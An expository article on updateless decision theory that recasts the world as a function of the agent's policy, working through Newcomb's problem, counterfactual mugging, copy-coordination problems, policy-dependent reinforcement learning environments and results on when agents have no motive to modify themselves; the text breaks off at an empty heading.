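# Treating the world as a function of the agent's policy in updateless decision theory

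## Newcomb-like problems and updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which the agent is a program and the world is a larger program that contains it. Wei Dai proposed it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), published on the discussion site LessWrong, to avoid several paradoxes in existing theories. A UDT agent evaluates how the world program would run if the agent's own code returned each possible output, then returns the output with the best expected result.

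Working out the effects of an agent's output can be very hard, because they may appear anywhere in the world's program. A common simplification avoids this difficulty by treating the world as a function that takes the agent's policy (its complete plan of what to do on every possible input) and returns an outcome. The agent can then choose by ordinary maximisation, comparing the policies and picking the one with the best outcome.

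### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known of the paradoxes, and Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) introduced it to philosophers. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice, putting the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and leaving the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this and knows that the predictor has an excellent record. In Nozick's version, the predictor has never, as far as the agent knows, been wrong about this agent's choices.

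| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column, but nearly all two-boxers end up in the right-hand column and nearly all one-boxers in the left-hand one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces the two rival answers to two readings of the phrase "the probability of a state if one performs an act". Evidential decision theory reads it as an ordinary conditional probability. The expected utility of an act A is then

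EU(A) = Σ P(K given A) × U(A and K),

summed over the possible states K of the world. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever way the agent chooses, and count utility in dollars. One-boxing has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Two-boxing has 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. So evidential decision theory takes one box.

Causal decision theory instead uses the probability that K would hold if the agent were to do A. Robert Stalnaker suggested this in a 1972 letter, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked it out in print in 1978. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and the agent can't change that, so the probability p that the million is there is the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes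 for every value of p.

One-boxers point out that they leave with more money. Causal decision theorists answer that the set-up rewards irrationality, and that a two-boxer who finds an empty box would have left with $1,000 less by taking only that box. Some of them still concede a good deal to one-boxers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal theorist can accept that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor looks, and still hold that the act of one-boxing is irrational when the time comes.

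UDT favours the disposition to one-box, as does any rule that picks the ex ante optimal policy, the one with the highest expected utility as judged before the agent observes anything. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, say that ex ante policy optimisation and evidential decision theory recommend one-boxing, while causal decision theory recommends two-boxing. They also explore how a causal decision theorist could justify one-boxing. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, an agent who is deciding may be the simulated one, in which case its choice to one-box causes the predictor to fill the box.

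The same puzzle can arise without a predictor with strange powers, as when two isolated people who think exactly alike each decide whether to cooperate with the other. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. For each person, the other's decision has the same role as the predictor's forecast, because it matches the person's own decision without being caused by it.

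### Policy, source code and world program

The word "disposition" is too loose for a theory about programs, and three more exact terms take over its work. A policy is a mapping from every input the agent could receive to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. The agent's source code is the particular program that computes its policy. Many different programs compute the same policy, as these two do:

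```
def agent_1(x):
    return "one box"

def agent_2(x):
    payoff = {"one box": 1000000, "two boxes": 1000}
    return max(payoff, key=payoff.get)
```

The first program has its answer built in. The second compares the payoffs it would get from each option with an accurate predictor, then returns the option with the larger payoff. Both return "one box" on every input, so they share a policy, and nobody could tell them apart from their answers alone, although their code is obviously different.

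A world program, finally, is a program whose execution represents one way the world might be, including whatever the agent does in it. Here is one for Newcomb's problem, with S standing for the agent's code and a predictor that makes its forecast by running that code in advance:

```
def world():
    forecast = S("boxes")
    opaque = 1000000 if forecast == "one box" else 0
    choice = S("boxes")
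    if choice == "one box":
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

`world()` is a constant world program, meaning that it takes no arguments. The agent appears in it only because the program contains the agent's code, or something equivalent to it. With agent_1 in place of S, the program returns 1,000,000 every time it runs, and neither an experimenter nor the agent can pass in a different choice.

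### Dai's proposal

Dai takes the perspective of an agent that has access to its source code S and to a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and that must choose an output string Y. The agent can't settle the choice by running S, because the question is what S ought to be. Dai therefore asks what follows if S, on input X, returns Y instead of some other string Z.

Some consequences of S returning Y on input X are easy to trace. Any program that calls S with input X receives Y at that point and continues accordingly. Dai calls these the computational consequences of Y. The Newcomb program above makes two such calls, one inside the predictor and one when the agent chooses between the boxes, and both return Y.

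Other consequences don't require the world program to call S. Suppose the predictor runs a rewritten version of the agent that has different text but gives the same output on every input, as agent_2 does with agent_1. What S returns then determines what the rewritten version returns, and therefore what the opaque box contains. Dai counts this as a logical consequence of Y. He also gives examples where the programs are not fully equivalent, such as a program that always returns the first bit of S's output and one that agrees with S on only some inputs.

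The agent's preferences are about how programs run. Dai gives S a list of world programs P1, P2, P3 and so on, one for each way the world might be, and a utility function over their execution histories. An execution history is the full record of one run. The utility function takes the whole list of histories at once, so an agent may care about combinations of what happens in different worlds. Often, though, the agent's preferences about each program are independent of what happens in the others, and the utility function then reduces to the more familiar form of a probability for each program and a utility for each way that program might run.

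What remains is to connect outputs to histories. An agent with limited reasoning power cannot be certain how every program on the list would run if S returned Y. Dai therefore assumes a subroutine, the mathematical intuition, which assigns probabilities to execution histories given a supposed output. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, states the result exactly. The mathematical intuition is a function M(X, Y, E). It gives the probability that the programs would run as the list of histories E describes if the algorithm were to return Y on input X, and for each X and Y these probabilities sum to one. On receiving X, the algorithm computes for every possible Y

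EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

summed over every E, and returns the Y for which the sum is largest. This is UDT1, the first version of the theory; a later one, UDT1.1, chooses a whole policy at once. Dai describes the search as brute force only for simplicity. He calls expected utility a placeholder, to stand until somebody settles how an agent should handle uncertainty about mathematical facts.

In the Newcomb program, a mathematical intuition that accounts for both calls to S assigns probability one to a payoff of $1,000,000 if Y is "one box" and $1,000 if Y is "two boxes", so UDT1 takes one box.

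### Why the agent does not update

When an ordinary Bayesian agent sees evidence, it sets the probability of every possibility the evidence excludes to zero and rescales the rest. UDT1 instead keeps the same weights on the world programs after receiving input X, which enters the formula only to specify which of the agent's outputs is under consideration. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?*, explains that the theory is called updateless because the agent maximises expected utility under its prior probabilities and never moves to the posterior ones.

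Skipping the Bayesian update often makes no difference to the agent's answer. Dai shows this with an urn of five red and five white balls, drawn one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it earns a logarithmic score, which rewards accurate probabilities. The agent's output on the input "one red so far" affects its score only in orderings of the balls that begin with red, so the other orderings cancel out when possible outputs are compared. The second ball is red in four ninths of the orderings that remain, so the output with the best average score is 4/9. A Bayesian would reach the same number by first eliminating the orderings that begin with white.

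The two methods give different answers when a world ruled out by the evidence still depends on the agent's output. Dai's example is counterfactual mugging. The agent has $100, and a reliable predictor named Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks for the $100. On tails, Omega pays $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. The coin lands heads. An agent that updates on this result dismisses the tails world, compares ending up with $0 to ending up with $100, and refuses.

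UDT1 keeps the probability of each world at one half. The tails world never calls S with the input "tails", but Omega's prediction in that world depends on what S returns on "heads", which is the output being chosen. If the prediction is always right, paying has an expected value of ½ × 0 + ½ × 10,100 = 5,050 and refusing has ½ × 100 + ½ × 100 = 100, so the agent pays. Omega need not be very accurate, because with Dai's numbers paying has the higher expected value whenever the mathematical intuition assigns the favourable prediction a probability more than one percentage point higher given "pay" than given "refuse".

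### Where the difficulty went

The formula is short because it leaves nearly all the reasoning to M. In the earlier example, the predictor runs a rewritten version of the agent. If M identifies that version as equivalent to S, the forecast varies with Y and UDT1 takes one box. If M traces only the literal calls to S, it finds a single call, at the boxes, and assigns the forecast the same probability whatever Y is. Two-boxing then comes out $1,000 ahead, as in causal decision theory. Both agents fit McAllister's definition of UDT1. The definition also leaves open how much M can learn from the programs. McAllister remarks that Dai generally seems to give M complete access to their source code, but that the formalism does not require this.

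M also has to evaluate suppositions about S's output, most of which are false. S is a fixed program, so it returns one particular string on a given X. A supposition that a fixed program returns something other than its actual output is called a logical counterfactual, and UDT1 has to evaluate one for every option it rejects. Dai describes two problems as open: how to handle mathematical uncertainty, and how to faithfully translate preferences about the physical universe into preferences about programs.

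Most formal models of agents don't face this difficulty because they assume that agent and world are separate and interact only through a given interface. This is often called the Cartesian assumption, or dualism. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist and compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses the buttons and has no reason to think that the game is simulating him. AIXI adapts its actions to what it observes, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

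An embedded agent, by contrast, is part of the world it reasons about, with no given interface between the two. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he can treat as a function from button presses to pictures. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve and has no such function. She is smaller than her world and made of the same stuff, and the world may contain other copies of her.

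Dai's agent, like Emmy, is part of the world it reasons about. Wyeth and Hutter accordingly list UDT among the embedded decision theories, as one of the more extreme departures from AIXI's framework. S has a well-defined input and output, but it has no list of the places in P1, P2 and the other programs where its output makes a difference. In a seven-line toy program, anyone can find these places by eye. But Dai means the physical universe to be one of the programs, with S as a subroutine or as something embedded in a mathematical object, and there a module that nobody has specified would have to find them.

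Writing the world as a function of the policy removes the need for the search. The problem statement specifies what the predictor and everything else would do under each policy, so the agent only has to choose the best one. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a learning agent of this kind. It keeps a set of candidate policies and scores each by its expected reward in the worst environment it still considers possible. For Newcomb-like problems, the agent's model of the environment takes the policy as an argument, and at each step the environment receives both the chosen policy and the action.

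Treating the world as a function of the agent's policy again places an interface between agent and world, although a wider one than AIXI's, since the whole policy passes through it. How much of Dai's theory this version keeps depends on whether a function of the policy can express every way a world might depend on an agent, and on where the agent gets that function.

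## Writing the world as a function of the policy

The Newcomb program `world()` takes no arguments, so its writer fixed what the agent does by including S in the code. To compare different choices, the writer has to replace S with a parameter.

The author looks for every place where the program computes an output of the agent, including the places where a predictor does so, and notes which input the agent would receive there. At each one, the author deletes the call to S and puts in a lookup of that input in a table π, then makes π an argument of the whole program. The result is a policy-parametrised world, W(π). For Newcomb's problem it looks like this:

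```
def W(pi):
    forecast = pi["boxes"]
    opaque = 1000000 if forecast == "one box" else 0
    choice = pi["boxes"]
    if choice == "one box":
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

W returns 1,000,000 for a policy of taking one box and 1,000 for a policy of taking both. The program no longer contains the agent's code.

If π_S is the policy that S computes, W(π_S) must equal the output of `world()`, but a faulty rewriting can also pass this check. Suppose S is agent_1, which always takes one box, and the programmer replaces the call at the boxes but forgets the one inside the predictor. The faulty program still correctly returns 1,000,000 for a one-boxing policy, but it returns 1,001,000 for a two-boxing policy because the forecast no longer varies with π. This is how a causal decision theorist sees the problem. Comparing W(π_S) with the output of `world()` would never expose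 the mistake, since it tests W only at the policy the agent actually has. The mistake is much easier to make in a longer program, where the predictor's link to the agent may be well hidden.

An agent is usually unsure which program describes its world. Let p(w) be the probability it gives to world w before it observes anything. It then chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ p(w) × E[U(W_w(π))],

summed over all worlds w. The expectation E covers chance events inside a world, such as a die roll, and drops out when the world is deterministic. As in UDT1, the weights stay fixed, and an observation x matters only at the end, when the agent looks up x in the policy it has chosen.

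An agent that cares about combinations of what happens in different worlds would instead maximise U(W_1(π), W_2(π), …), with each W constructed as before.

### Counterfactual mugging as a function

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a program P(coin). On heads, the program calls S("heads") to find out whether the agent hands over the $100. On tails, it calls `Omega_Predict(S, "heads")` instead. The agent gives each run a weight of one half, so P amounts to two constant programs, one for each result of the coin. Replacing both calls with lookups gives:

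```
def W(coin, pi):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "heads" and pi["heads"] == "pay":
        balance -= 100
    if coin == "tails" and pi["heads"] == "pay":
        balance += 10000
    return balance
```

| Policy on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The replacement is harmless on heads, because the original line already calls S. On tails, it assumes that Omega is a perfect predictor, because it substitutes the agent's actual response for the output of Omega_Predict, a function whose contents Dai doesn't show. Dai leaves the agent to judge Omega's accuracy using its mathematical intuition, but it can't do this in the rewritten program, which no longer includes Omega_Predict.

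In *Counterfactual Mugging*, the post that posed the problem, Omega asks for money on tails and pays on heads, the reverse of Dai's labels. The post also stipulates that once Omega has asked for the $100, the agent's answer will change nothing else in reality. The table, which uses Dai's labels, is consistent with this, since paying only costs the agent $100 in the heads column and the whole gain is in the tails column.

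No line of the program looks up the entry for "tails", so policies that differ only there have the same expected balance.

### Why the argument has to be a whole policy

W can safely take a single action as its argument when only one input matters. In 2010 Dai found a problem with two relevant inputs that exposed a fault in UDT1, the version of his theory in which the agent chooses an output for the input it has received.

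Omega copies the agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and tells each copy its number. Each copy then chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

Using UDT1, the copy that receives the input "1" considers what would follow if S returned "A" on this input. The payoff also depends on what S returns on "2", so the mathematical intuition has to link the two outputs. Suppose S(1) = A implies S(2) = A. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = B, so the copies match either way and both options look worthless. Suppose instead that S(1) = A implies S(2) = B. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = A, so both options look worth $10 and the agent may as well choose A. But the other copy runs the same code and reasons the same way, so it also chooses A and the copies get nothing.

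Two people who could talk beforehand would easily agree that number 1 takes A and number 2 takes B. UDT1 can't adopt that plan because it optimises one output and infers the other. Dai had assumed that choosing the best output for each input separately would produce the best overall mapping, but in this case it doesn't.

His repair, UDT1.1, puts the received input aside and compares complete mappings from inputs to outputs. With two inputs and two options there are four:

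| π(1) | π(2) | Each copy receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two mappings tie for best. The copies run the same program, so they break the tie in the same way. If they both choose the third row, copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B. Without a shared tie-break, copy 1 might choose the third row and copy 2 the fourth, and both would return A. Dai offers the repair only for agents that have the same source code and the same preferences. He took the example as a bad sign for the harder case of agents that differ in both, because if reasoning about correlated choices can fail an agent and its copy, it may well fail to produce good and fair outcomes among agents with less in common.

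For the two copies, W(π) gives each copy $10 if π(1) differs from π(2) and nothing otherwise. No function of a single action can express this, because the payoff from "A" depends on what the other copy chooses. The number of possible payoffs grows quickly as inputs are added. Four inputs with two actions each give sixteen policies, and a predictor that knows the agent's responses to all four inputs could assign any payoff to each policy.

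An agent that improves its policy one entry at a time can miss the best policy, so it needs to compare whole policies. Suppose instead that the copies get $2 each if both choose A, $1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If the policy has both copies choose B, changing either entry alone lowers the payoff from $1 to $0. A search that changes one entry at a time therefore stops there, although having both choose A would pay twice as much.

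### The mathematical intuition as part of the problem

McAllister adapts his formal statement to UDT1.1 by giving the mathematical intuition M a single mapping f from inputs to outputs, in place of one input and one output. M(f, E) is then the probability that the world programs would run as the list E describes if the algorithm were to implement f. The algorithm computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

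summed over every E, for each mapping f that it might, for all it knows, be implementing. It picks the mapping f* with the largest sum. None of this uses any input. When an input X arrives, the algorithm returns f*(X), and McAllister points out that as long as it remembers f* it never has to calculate another expected utility.

Now suppose the agent receives W_1, W_2 and so on, in place of the constant programs P1, P2 and so on. If the worlds are deterministic, each mapping f leads to exactly one list of histories, the one that results from running every W on f. M(f, E) is therefore 1 for that list and 0 for all others. The sum shrinks to a single term,

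EU(f) = U(W_1(f), W_2(f), …),

and with independent preferences this is Σ p(w) × U(W_w(f)), the objective from the start. If the worlds involve chance, M(f, E) is the probability that the programs produce E when they run on f. In either case, the agent can calculate M from the programs it has received and has no need of an intuition.

The translation also works in reverse. Any M(f, E) assigns to each mapping f a probability distribution over lists of histories, and so does a randomised function of the policy. A policy-parametrised world and the mathematical intuition of UDT1.1 are therefore the same kind of mathematical object. Dai's agent has to work out M for itself, whereas in a policy-parametrised world M is part of the problem statement. In counterfactual mugging, for example, writing the lookup of "heads" into the tails branch specifies that a policy of paying leads to $10,100 there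 with probability one.

### Worlds that unfold in steps

W takes a policy and returns a complete outcome. Alex Appel, who has tried to turn UDT into a workable algorithm, uses a version that unfolds over n steps. At each step the agent receives an observation and may then act. A policy specifies an action π(h) for every history h of fewer than n observations. The environment e assigns to each such history a map from whole policies to probability distributions over the next observation. Write e(π, h)(o) for the probability that o comes next. The probability of a complete history is then a product with one factor per step,

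P(o1 o2 … on) = e(π, empty)(o1) × e(π, o1)(o2) × … × e(π, o1 … o(n−1))(on),

where "empty" stands for the history with no observations in it. The agent has a utility between 0 and 1 for each complete history, and it picks the policy with the highest expected utility. An environment of this form is a policy-selection environment. The histories don't need to include the agent's actions, because a deterministic policy already determines them. There are a great many such environments, since each has to specify a response to every combination of policy and history.

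In this form, counterfactual mugging has two steps. The first observation is heads or tails, with probability one half each under every policy. The second is the final balance. If π("heads") is "pay", the balance is 0 after heads and 10,100 after tails. If π("heads") is "refuse", the balance is 100 after either result. The distribution that follows tails therefore depends on what the agent would do after heads, even though that history can no longer occur once the coin has landed tails.

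The usual environment in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards) cannot depend on the agent in this way. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, define the two kinds of environment side by side. The agent receives a percept x, made up of a reward and an observation, and responds with an action y. An ordinary environment computes the next percept from what has happened so far:

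μ(x1 y1 … xn yn).

An extended environment also has the agent's policy as an argument:

μ(π, x1 y1 … xn yn).

When nothing is random, the record of percepts and actions is redundant in the extended version, since π and the number of steps determine it. Alexander and colleagues keep the record anyway to make the comparison clear.

One of their examples is a series of rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. In a room with a button, the agent gets +1 for pushing it and −1 for leaving it alone. In a room without one, its action makes no difference, and it gets −1 if it would have pushed a button had there been one and +1 if it wouldn't have. Pushing every button earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn on average, and never pushing earns −0.25 + 0.75 = +0.5. Yet whenever the agent sees a button, pushing it earns +1 and has no bad consequences then or later. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard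 learning algorithms in this environment for 100,000 steps, and the algorithms' average rewards ranged from about −0.50 to −0.24 per turn.

An extended environment can consult π to find how the agent would respond to a button without ever showing the agent one. An ordinary environment can't imitate this by showing the agent a button, recording its response, and then rewinding to the room without one, because it can rewind only itself. The agent would remember the button, and the memory might change what it did next.

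Reinforcement learning researchers usually model a task as a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend on the current state and the action taken. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, lets both depend on the policy as well. One of its examples is a self-driving car. If the car drives carefully or aggressively at random each day, other drivers don't know which style it is using and treat it the same either way, so careful driving appears to work well. But once a whole fleet is known to drive carefully, other drivers start to cut in. They are responding to the policy, so a trial that varied only each day's behaviour would not reveal this effect.

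Their policies assign probabilities to actions, where McAllister's mappings return one definite output. Let q be the probability of one-boxing. In their version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing pays 10 with probability q and otherwise 0, while two-boxing pays 15 with probability q and otherwise 5. For any fixed policy, two-boxing is better by 5. The average reward for following the policy is

q × 10q + (1 − q) × (5 + 10q) = 5 + 5q,

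which is highest when q = 1, so the best policy is always to take one box.

Leaving probabilities out of π can rule out the best policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent stays in Damascus or flees to Aleppo, and Death goes to whichever city he predicts the agent will be in. Bell and colleagues give survival a reward of 10 and have Death predict each city with the same probability that the policy assigns to it. If the agent stays with probability q, its average reward is 20q(1 − q). This is zero if the agent always stays or always flees, and reaches its maximum of 5 when the agent decides by tossing a fair coin.

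Once π contains probabilities, the problem statement must also specify what the predictor has access to. The Newcomb program above looks up "boxes" twice. If each lookup is a separate random draw, an agent that one-boxes half the time will match the forecast only half the time. If the program draws once and uses the result in both places, the forecast is always right. Bell and colleagues use separate draws, reasoning that an AI system can act more or less randomly while its probabilities remain predictable, for instance to somebody with its source code. They note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem the predictor forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee. An ordinary Markov decision process can represent those versions. The predictor in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical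 RL For Worst-Case Robustness* also reads the policy, and is "perfect" if it forecasts one-boxing at the same rate as the agent one-boxes.

### Inputs that never occur

A policy specifies an action even for inputs that the agent will never receive if it follows that policy, and what it specifies for them can determine the outcome. The standard example is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent, so that the agent sees whether the large box is full or empty before it chooses. The predictor works out what the agent would do on seeing the million in the large box, and puts the million there only if the agent would then take that box alone.

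```
def W(pi):
    box = 1000000 if pi["full"] == "one box" else 0
    seen = "full" if box > 0 else "empty"
    if pi[seen] == "one box":
        return box
    return box + 1000
```

| On seeing it full | On seeing it empty | What the agent sees | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | Full | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Two boxes | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Two boxes | One box | Empty | $0 |
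| Two boxes | Two boxes | Empty | $1,000 |

An agent with either of the last two policies never sees a full box, but its box is empty because of what it would do if it saw one. If the table recorded only the agent's responses to what it actually saw, the last two rows would have no entry for "full", and W could not run. The entry for "empty" is not used in the first two rows, so their payoffs are equal.

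The predictor's rule needs careful wording. If the predictor instead filled the box exactly when the agent will in fact take one box, the problem would not define a function of the policy. The policy in the third row takes both boxes if the large one is full and one box if it is empty. If the predictor fills the box, the agent takes both, so the box should have been empty; if the predictor leaves it empty, the agent takes one, so it should have been full. The predictor therefore can't follow the reworded rule, and the problem has no outcome for this policy. For the policy in the second row, it has two outcomes, because the rule is satisfied whether the box is full or empty. The original rule avoids both problems by making the contents depend only on the policy's entry for "full".

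There is also a philosophical worry about asking what an agent would do in circumstances that can't arise. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* (2018) raises it for Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver finds someone stranded in the desert and takes them to town only if he predicts that they will pay him on arrival. The post assigns a loss of 1,000,000 to being left in the desert and a loss of 50 to paying. If the driver is never wrong, a hitchhiker who never pays can't be in town. Supposing that they are in town contradicts the problem statement, and because anything follows from a contradiction, we can't use that supposition to work out what the hitchhiker would do.

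Giving the driver a tiny chance of error, say one in 10,000, makes the situation possible again. The post argues that this isn't enough, since an agent might reasonably want to treat a perfect predictor differently from a nearly perfect one. It proposes separating situations from inputs. Asking how a never-paying hitchhiker behaves in an impossible situation is meaningless, but its decision algorithm is a program that can still be given the input representing being in town, and the output is what the driver needs to know. An update to the post acknowledges that UDT already works in much this way, because its mappings have entries even for observations that a particular agent could not consistently make.

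With the inputs separated in this way, W(π) for the hitchhiker returns −50 if π("town") is "pay" and −1,000,000 otherwise. The second case involves no contradiction, because a hitchhiker whose policy is to refuse never reaches town.

Alexander and colleagues prove that dependence on inputs the agent never receives separates extended environments from ordinary ones. They compare two agents. The first always chooses action a. The second does the same except after one particular history, in which it has already chosen b, and there it chooses b again. Neither agent ever makes that earlier choice of b, so neither ever reaches that history. Their extended environment first checks what the agent would do after that history, gives a reward of 1 for a and 0 for anything else, and gives no reward afterwards. The first agent gets a total reward of 1 and the second gets 0. In any ordinary environment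 they would receive identical rewards, because they would behave identically at every step. When the world is a function of the policy, two agents therefore have the same policy only if they agree on every input, including those that neither will ever receive.

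## What is gained: choice as maximisation over policies

The definition of W is demanding because a policy must specify an output for every input, including inputs the agent never receives. But an agent that has W can decide by ordinary optimisation, without having to ask what would be true if its own program behaved differently.

### A defined outcome for every policy

UDT1 relies on logical counterfactuals, as does functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz explains why this worried him when he refereed their paper for a philosophy journal. Mathematicians suppose false things in proofs by contradiction, but they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and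 would also contain a million. An agent that supposes a mathematical falsehood while staying certain of basic arithmetic also no longer has coherent probabilities. And it isn't clear whether the agent may hold fixed the function's outputs in other decision problems while changing its output in this one.

These problems don't arise for W(π). To evaluate two-boxing, the agent runs W on a table whose entry for "boxes" is "two boxes", and W returns $1,000. The table is a valid input whatever S computes, and its other entries are also specified, so it is clear what stays fixed. Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares don't suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem", which is an ordinary possibility, since some agents do choose A. Running W on π comes close to his suggestion. W may be wrong about what such agents would get, but it returns a value for every option,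 which isn't guaranteed with agents that search for proofs about their own output.

### A best policy exists

With m inputs and k actions, there are k^m deterministic policies. Because this number is finite, at least one of them has the highest expected utility, though several may tie.

There are infinitely many policies that assign probabilities to actions, so the argument needs one more condition. A best policy still exists if expected utility varies continuously with the probabilities, but otherwise there may be none. Suppose a predictor pays 100q dollars to an agent that one-boxes with probability q, but pays nothing if q is exactly 1. An agent with q = 0.99 could earn more with q = 0.999, and any other q below 1 can be improved in the same way. The problem itself has no best policy, so no decision procedure could find one.

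### The problem apart from the procedure

The worlds, their prior probabilities and the utility function determine the best achievable score, regardless of the procedure used to pursue it. Quite different procedures can therefore be compared against the same number. For instance, in the rooms with buttons that Alexander and colleagues built, the four learning algorithms scored between 0.74 and 1.00 less per turn than a policy of never pushing.

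Once worlds and policies are both programs, updateless choice can look almost trivial. If W returns a utility, the whole decision rule is:

```
def best_policy(W, policies):
    return max(policies, key=W)
```

This formulation has no special operators for intervening on causes or on mathematical facts. A predictor that runs the agent's policy and a twin that shares it are both represented as further lookups in π, and using the same value in two places is ordinary in programming.

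The rival theories can also be written in this notation. Here is Newcomb's problem as a causal decision theorist sees it:

```
def W_causal(pi, act):
    forecast = pi["boxes"]
    opaque = 1000000 if forecast == "one box" else 0
    if act == "one box":
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

The agent now has a second input, `act`, which it can set after the forecast and without the predictor's knowledge. For any fixed `pi`, two-boxing earns $1,000 more than one-boxing. If agents could really do this, two-boxing would be correct. A cosmic ray would have this effect if it flipped a bit in the agent's hardware just as the agent chose, and the predictor couldn't have foreseen it. So the dispute over Newcomb's problem is at least partly about which program describes it.

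The claim of triviality is fair for the rule and unfair for the theory, because the two-line function receives W ready-made.

Even so, it helps to put the details of a problem in the program, where everyone can inspect them. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a counterfactual mugging with a biased coin. Omega asks for $10 on heads, and on tails it may pay $100. Every bias is equally likely beforehand, and the agent first sees some demonstration flips. In one version, Omega considers what the agent would do after the flips it actually saw. If those flips put the probability of heads at h, paying is worth 100(1 − h) − 10h, so the agent should pay when h is below 10/11. In another version, Omega pays with a probability equal to the agent's overall probability of handing over the money, across all the flips it might have seen. Paying after a particular set of flips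 then contributes ½ × 100 − 10h, weighted by the probability of those flips. That is positive for every h, so the agent should always pay.

The same maximisation gives both answers, so nobody has to decide in advance whether a rational agent updates. In the first version the agent behaves as if it had updated on the demonstration flips, and in the second it ignores them.

### No reason to precommit

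Before Newcomb's predictor makes its prediction, a causal decision theorist would pay to be bound to one-boxing. An agent that already follows the ex ante optimal policy π* gains nothing from binding itself. Any commitment it could make amounts to adopting some other policy π', which by definition has no higher expected utility than π*. This argument holds only when policies are judged ex ante, using the agent's initial probabilities.

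Demski and his co-authors make the argument precise. They want to know when an AI system would leave its own safeguards in place, and more generally which properties of an agent "tile", meaning that the agent has no motive to change them. Some actions in their model are self-modifying: taking one on input 1 might force the agent's response to input 2. Each has a harmless twin, which looks identical from outside but modifies nothing, as when a robot only pretends to use a soldering iron on its circuits. Take a policy, replace every self-modifying action with its twin, and write the forced responses directly into the table. The result is the effective policy, which behaves the same outwardly without any self-modification. (The model assumes that this process always ends in a unique result.)

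Their first theorem shows that UDT1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy, assuming Policy Fairness, the condition that policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. A self-modifying policy's effective policy is also a candidate, contains no self-modification, and by assumption does equally well. The agent may therefore be indifferent to modifying itself, but it never needs to.

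Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because UDT1.1 chooses all its responses in one computation, so there is no later decision for the agent to trust or distrust. A realistic agent has to do new work when it faces a situation, and can't predict exactly what it will decide. They therefore return to UDT1, which chooses one response at a time while uncertain about the rest.

An agent using UDT1 can have a reason to modify itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased, and is told which attempt it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If its prior implies that it will probably press red on the other attempt, it presses red. The agent would do better to change its decision theory to UDT1.1.

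The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each action in that policy also looks at least as good when the agent considers that action alone. Under this assumption and Policy Fairness, UDT1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. But this self-trust comes almost entirely from the first assumption, which the paper calls "bold and unjustifiable".

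A third theorem replaces it with five narrower assumptions:

- A self-modifying action changes exactly one response, on a different input, and can't force further self-modification.
- Its expected utility equals that of its harmless twin in an agent whose policy already contains the forced response.
- The agent knows that it follows the UDT1 rule, though not which actions the rule will produce.
- The agent is certain that its best response to one input, judged alone, remains part of the best plan when it also optimises a response to another.
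- It values "whatever response is jointly best" at least as highly as the best pair of responses is actually worth.

The last of these is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. They present all these results as mathematical sketches. Their firmest result is for the easy case, where one maximisation covers everything the agent will ever do.

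### Taylor's theorem

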